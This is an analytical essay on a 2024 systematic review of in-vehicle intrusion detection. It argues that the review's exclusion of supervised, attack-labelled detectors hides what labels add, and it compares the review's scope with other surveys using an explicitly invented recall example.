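When a review of attack detectors leaves out supervised ones, its readers can't tell how much attack labels improve detection. They may learn that a one-class detector catches a known attack 85% of the time, but not whether a supervised detector would catch it 86% or 99% of the time. The 2024 review by Solaas and colleagues leaves out supervised detectors. That was a defensible way to limit a survey of anomaly detection, but it makes the survey a weak basis for choosing a car's detector. The right choice depends partly on what share of future attacks will be of known types, which nobody has measured.

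### From 2,160 records to 203 studies

In a systematic review, researchers search databases with fixed terms and use written rules to decide which results to keep. Solaas and colleagues found 2,160 records and kept 203, or about 9%. One of their rules excluded models "built on supervised models". The totals alone don't show how many studies this rule removed, because a database search also returns duplicates and off-topic papers.

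Solaas and colleagues name two limitations of their review in the preprint, but they don't list the exclusion of supervised methods as one. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic Literature Review* (Solaas, Mariconti and Tuptuk, 2025), gives the same totals and doesn't mention the exclusion. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably assume that the 203 studies covered every common way of detecting attacks on cars.

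Excluding supervised methods affects one of the review's main findings, that the most common techniques are LSTMs, convolutional networks, autoencoders and one-class support vector machines. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (2024) does not exclude them, and its methods for the CAN bus include random forests, ordinary support vector machines, XGBoost and Bayesian networks trained on labelled attacks. The review's rule would leave out most of these. Its ranking therefore describes only part of the field, and one-class support vector machines may rank high partly because of the rule.

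Leaving supervised methods out probably has less effect on the findings about data. Researchers who build classifiers have no obvious source of real attacks that others lack, so they too have to stage, simulate or inject attacks.

### What "supervised" could mean

The rule's wording is ambiguous because many detectors that need no attack labels still use supervised learning. *Towards a CAN IDS based on a neural-network data field predictor* (2018) describes one. For each identifier, an LSTM receives the last ten payloads and learns to predict the next. This is technically supervised learning because every training example has a correct answer, but that answer is the next payload in the recording, so nobody has to label messages as normal or as attacks.

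The detector then turns each prediction error into a probability. If y is the actual payload and ŷ the predicted one, the error is e = ‖y − ŷ‖. With μ and σ as the average and standard deviation of the errors on the training data, the detector calculates

z = (e − μ)/σ

p = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An error three standard deviations above average gives a p of about 0.001, and a lower p makes the message more suspicious. Attack labels play no part in either formula.

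Solaas and colleagues probably excluded only models trained on examples labelled as attacks. Excluding every model trained with correct answers would rule out this detector, nearly every other forecaster, and arguably autoencoders, since they learn to reproduce a known target. But LSTMs and autoencoders are among the most common techniques in the review, so the rule must be narrower than that.

Even that reading leaves a gap, because developers can also use attack labels to choose an alarm threshold, as Koltai and colleagues did for CANet. If the rule covers only the model, the review would include such a study even though its scores depend on labels.

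### Did the rule hold?

Two studies featured in the review may have trained on attack labels. The conference version of one, *Anomaly Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using LSTM and Gaussian Naïve Bayes* (Mansourian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes a two-part detector. An LSTM trained on attack-free data predicts the next CAN message, and a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier then uses the prediction errors to classify messages as normal or attack.

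A naive Bayes classifier normally needs examples of both classes. For a single error e, it calculates

P(attack | e) = π·N(e; μ₁, σ₁) / (π·N(e; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − π)·N(e; μ₀, σ₀))

Here N is the height of a bell curve at e, and π is the assumed share of attacks. The average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of normal errors come from normal traffic. The same figures for attacks, μ₁ and σ₁, must come from other data, usually labelled attacks.

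Suppose normal errors average 1, attack errors average 4, both have the same spread, and π is one half. The classifier then raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold of 2.5, halfway between the averages. If attack errors averaged 2, the threshold would fall to 1.5. In this simple case, the labels only set the threshold. With errors from several signals, the labels would also determine how much weight each signal gets.

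Mansourian and colleagues accurately call the LSTM a "one-class classifier", but they don't say in the abstract how they trained the naive Bayes part. They could have avoided labels by inventing plausible attack errors, though that would be unusual. They report accuracy and F1 of nearly 100% on two datasets, including Car-Hacking, and better results than a one-class support vector machine, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. If naive Bayes learned from labelled attacks, it had information that those methods normally do without, and the comparison is weak evidence of which method models normal traffic best.

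The other study is *Multi-Sensors Space and Time Dimension Based Intrusion Detection System in Automated Vehicles* (2023). Its detector arranges readings from several sensors into matrices that represent how each sensor relates to the others, and a convolutional network classifies the matrices. A second model uses the Mahalanobis distance to detect abrupt changes from one moment to the next.

The Mahalanobis part needs only normal data. A convolutional classifier normally needs labelled examples of every class, so this detector is supervised if its classes are "normal" and "attack". The abstract doesn't identify the classes, but these are the most likely ones because the designers built the network to detect intrusions. Other classes are possible. Aldeen and colleagues, for instance, trained their model to recognise manoeuvres and used no attacks.

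It would be a serious loss if a stricter reading of the rule removed this study, because few others test "confederate" attacks, in which someone falsifies several sensors at once. Many spoofing detectors are designed on the assumption that this won't happen. The study's detector made small gains over related work, up to 3.01% in accuracy and 3.04% in F1.

Solaas and colleagues also cite MTH-IDS, a hybrid detector, although this doesn't prove that they counted it among the 203. These cases suggest that the rule was not strictly applied, but they don't show how many supervised detectors were included. Readers therefore can't assume that the review's studies are all label-free or treat the few exceptions as a fair sample of supervised work.

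### Reasons to leave classifiers out

The shortage of real attack data is one reason to exclude supervised detectors, but it weakens the evidence for one-class detectors too. If nobody has recorded attacks on customers' cars, a classifier has to learn from staged or simulated attacks and may be useless against real ones. One-class detectors also need staged or simulated attacks for testing, and a recording good enough for that can usually train a classifier, provided the researchers test it on separate recordings. The case for excluding supervised detectors is stronger for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, since a classifier has no examples of them to learn from.

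Shortcuts in a dataset can also inflate the scores of supervised classifiers. A review that listed these inflated scores next to those of one-class detectors could make the classifiers look much better than they are.

Excluding every classifier is a crude way to address this because it removes careful studies that withheld whole vehicles or attack types, yet keeps one-class studies with near-perfect scores on the easy Car-Hacking dataset. A reviewer could instead record how each study divided its data and give less weight to weak tests, whatever the type of detector.

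There is also a good practical reason to limit a review's scope. Of the 76 detection studies that the survey by Althunayyan and colleagues sorts by attack type, 38 dealt only with known attacks. If the wider literature has similar proportions, including classifiers could roughly double the number of studies to read, and Solaas and colleagues already had 203. A review would lose less evidence if it included supervised studies only when they also tested a one-class detector on the same recordings. Such studies are the most useful for judging what labels add, and there would be far fewer of them.

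Leaving supervised methods out of a survey of anomaly detection can also be justified by definition. Althunayyan and colleagues follow an established distinction between signature-based detectors, which look for known attacks, and anomaly-based detectors, which look for new ones. On this view, a classifier trained on floods and forged gear messages isn't an anomaly detector, so it falls outside the survey's scope. Other researchers define anomaly detection more broadly. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) treats supervised detection as one form of it.

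A safety review should assess how well a car can detect attacks by any available means, whatever the technique is called. The narrower definition is reasonable in a survey of one technique.

### What readers can't learn

A one-class detector's score is hard to interpret by itself. If the detector misses half the masquerade attacks in a test, the attacks may have left no usable trace in the traffic, or the detector may have overlooked the trace they left. In the first case, a carmaker would need another source of data or some form of message authentication. In the second, a better model or a few labels might be enough.

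A classifier trained on the same recordings can help distinguish these cases. For example, results from Ameen and colleagues' graph network showed that most of ROAD's masquerades leave usable traces. A classifier's failure would be weaker evidence that traces are absent, because it might have been the wrong model or had too few examples. A review that omits supervised results leaves readers without this comparison.

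A review that leaves out supervised methods also gives no benchmark for attacks that have already happened. Althunayyan and colleagues describe one such attack, on a Toyota RAV4 owned by the cybersecurity researcher Ian Tabor. Tabor found damage around the front bumper and headlight and first suspected vandals. Investigators found that thieves had reached the CAN bus through exposed wiring and sent forged messages that unlocked the doors and started the engine.

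Once engineers understand how an attack was used to steal a car, they can repeat it on a similar car and record labelled examples. Owners of that model would then want to know how reliably a detector catches that attack. A classifier trained on those examples might catch it almost every time with very few false alarms, while a one-class detector with the same false alarm rate might miss many cases. A review that covers only one-class detectors can't show that difference, even though regulators expect manufacturers to deal with known threats.

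A review that leaves out supervised methods also omits evidence on how well they identify the type of attack. A review that included classifiers could report which attack types they confuse and whether those mistakes would trigger the wrong response.

Combined detectors are the hardest to classify under the rule. *A Robust Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection System for In-Vehicle Network Security* (2024) describes a system that includes an LSTM autoencoder trained only on normal data. The autoencoder reads the identifier and data fields within each message in order. Many other detectors read a sequence of messages, which can change with ordinary events such as someone opening a door.

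If a system combines a stage trained only on normal data with one trained on attack labels, a strict rule against supervised methods would exclude the entire system. The review would lose the results of the normal-only stage and any evidence of how many extra attacks it caught. A looser rule would keep the system, but readers might mistake its overall score for that of a detector trained without attack labels.

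### An invented example

The choice between a supervised detector and a one-class detector depends on the mix of known and new attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that the supervised detector catches 98% of known attacks and 20% of new ones, the one-class detector catches 85% of known attacks and 70% of new ones, and both raise false alarms equally often.

If p is the share of attacks that are of known types, the two detectors have the same overall recall when

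0.98p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.85p + 0.70(1 − p)

The supervised detector catches 13 percentage points more of the known attacks, and the one-class detector catches 50 points more of the new ones. The supervised detector therefore catches more attacks overall only if known attacks make up more than about 79% of the total, which is 50/(13 + 50).

The last column of the table shows a pair of detectors that raises an alarm when either one does. It gives the worst case, in which the pair catches only what the better detector for each kind of attack catches alone.

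| Share of attacks that are known | Supervised detector | One-class detector | Both together, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.6% | 73.0% | 75.6% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 95.2% |

The pair has the highest recall in every row, but it could raise up to twice as many false alarms as either detector alone. To keep the false alarm rate unchanged, an engineer would have to make both thresholds stricter, which would lower recall somewhat. Whether the pair would still have the highest recall depends on how quickly each detector's recall falls as its threshold rises, which studies of combined detectors could measure.

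The break-even point is sensitive to the detection rates used. If the supervised detector caught 40% of new attacks instead of 20%, the break-even point would fall to about 70%. If the one-class detector caught 95% of known attacks instead of 85%, it would rise to about 94%. Real results vary more than this, as the random forest's results did across the can-train-and-test sub-datasets.

The calculation also treats all missed attacks as equally harmful. If missing a new attack did twice as much damage as missing a known one, perhaps because engineers had no response ready, the supervised detector would be better only when more than about 88% of attacks were known.

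### Why nobody knows the real share

Published incident statistics aren't broken down the way this calculation requires. Althunayyan and colleagues cite industry figures for 2023 in which 95% of cyberattacks were remote and 85% were long-range. These figures describe how the attackers reached the vehicle. An attacker using a mobile network and one with a cable under the dashboard could send the same forged messages, and a detector on the CAN bus would have no basis for distinguishing them.

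The share of attacks that are known also differs between detectors, since an attack is "known" only if the training data included something like it. The RAV4 theft could be a known attack for a manufacturer that had recorded it and a new one for a competitor that had not. Attackers may also lower the share, because if they learn that a car relies on a classifier, they have a reason to avoid the attacks it was trained on.

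Even a manufacturer that monitored all its cars could overestimate the share of attacks that are known. Suppose half of all attacks are known and the manufacturer counts only the attacks that the supervised detector in the example catches. Out of 100 attacks, it would count 49 of the 50 known ones and 10 of the 50 new ones, so known attacks would make up 83% of its count. That is above the break-even point, so the manufacturer would keep the supervised detector, even though it catches only 59% of the attacks and the one-class detector would catch 77.5%.

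Counting with the one-class detector would give a better estimate of 55%, because its recall differs less between known and new attacks. But someone would still have to examine each alarm to decide whether the attack type was known. A classifier could do part of that sorting, which is another reason to want evidence on how well classifiers identify attack types.

### Where other reviews draw the line

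Other reviews of similar literature have included supervised detectors and noted which ones were supervised. Althunayyan and colleagues searched for papers published up to January 2025 and sorted detectors by whether they find known attacks, new attacks or both, so readers can easily find evidence on combined systems. But their review covers only learning-based detectors for in-vehicle networks, which leaves out satellite spoofing and false lidar objects.

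Hassan, Din and Mohmand (2026) cover a broader area in *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*, including communication between vehicles and with roadside equipment. They searched seven databases, mainly for work from January 2020 to August 2026, and excluded papers that were duplicated, unavailable in English, short of technical detail or irrelevant to vehicle security. They had no rule against supervised methods. However, their search terms required a mention of artificial intelligence or a related technique, so they could have missed a study of a simple timer that detects when a control unit goes silent.

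The 189 sources in the review by Hassan and colleagues aren't directly comparable with the 203 studies of Solaas and colleagues, because the 189 include other surveys, technical standards and papers that introduce datasets. Hassan and colleagues stopped searching when further searches turned up no new major category of method, dataset, attack or deployment. This is a sensible way to cover every topic, but it doesn't ensure that they found most of the evidence on any one of them. A reader could therefore learn that combined detectors exist without getting a fair picture of how well they work.

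Moriano and colleagues studied detectors that adapt to new data in cyber-physical systems, such as vehicles, power grids and industrial plants. They analysed 65 papers in detail, 18 of them surveys, and classified the work by how the detectors learn. Their labels are easy to misread, because they use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data alone and "unsupervised" for methods that require no training data.

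Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) chose a different scope for *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed methods for detecting unusual objects and scenes in camera, lidar and radar data, and excluded anomalies caused by adversarial attacks. They state this exclusion in the introduction, so readers can see at once that the survey isn't evidence about spoofing.

| Review | Admits supervised detectors | Covers attacks | How it sorts the evidence on labels |
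|---|---|---|---|
| Solaas and colleagues | No, by its stated rule | Yes, with faults and road hazards | Not applicable if the rule holds |
| Althunayyan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | By known attacks, new attacks or both |
| Hassan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | By AI technique |
| Moriano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | By supervised, semi-supervised or unsupervised learning |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Yes | No | By use of anomalous training data, for cameras only |

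Bogdoll and colleagues exclude a type of event, which narrows their question to natural hazards but lets them compare every method that addresses it. Solaas and colleagues exclude a type of detector instead, so they still ask the broad question of how to find anomalies in vehicles but leave out some methods that could answer it.

A review can mark which methods need anomalous data during training instead of excluding them. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues does this for its 25 camera methods, seven of which need such data. Readers who care only about label-free detection can skip those seven, and others can compare the two groups. The survey's lidar methods include one that a rule against labelled anomalies would have excluded, a version of Deep SAD that learned from scans made in both rain and dry weather. In simulation, its scores had a correlation of up to 0.82 with the amount of rainfall.

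A single yes-or-no column can still hide the use of artificial anomalies. Bogdoll and colleagues list JSR-Net as needing no anomalous data, but its designers trained part of it on road images into which they had pasted patches of noise or other scenery, labelled as anomalies. The entry is correct if only real anomalies count, although the method did learn from labelled examples. The same problem would arise for a CAN detector trained on artificial attacks. Reviewers could avoid it by recording separately whether a study used real, staged or artificial attacks to train the model, set the threshold and test the detector.
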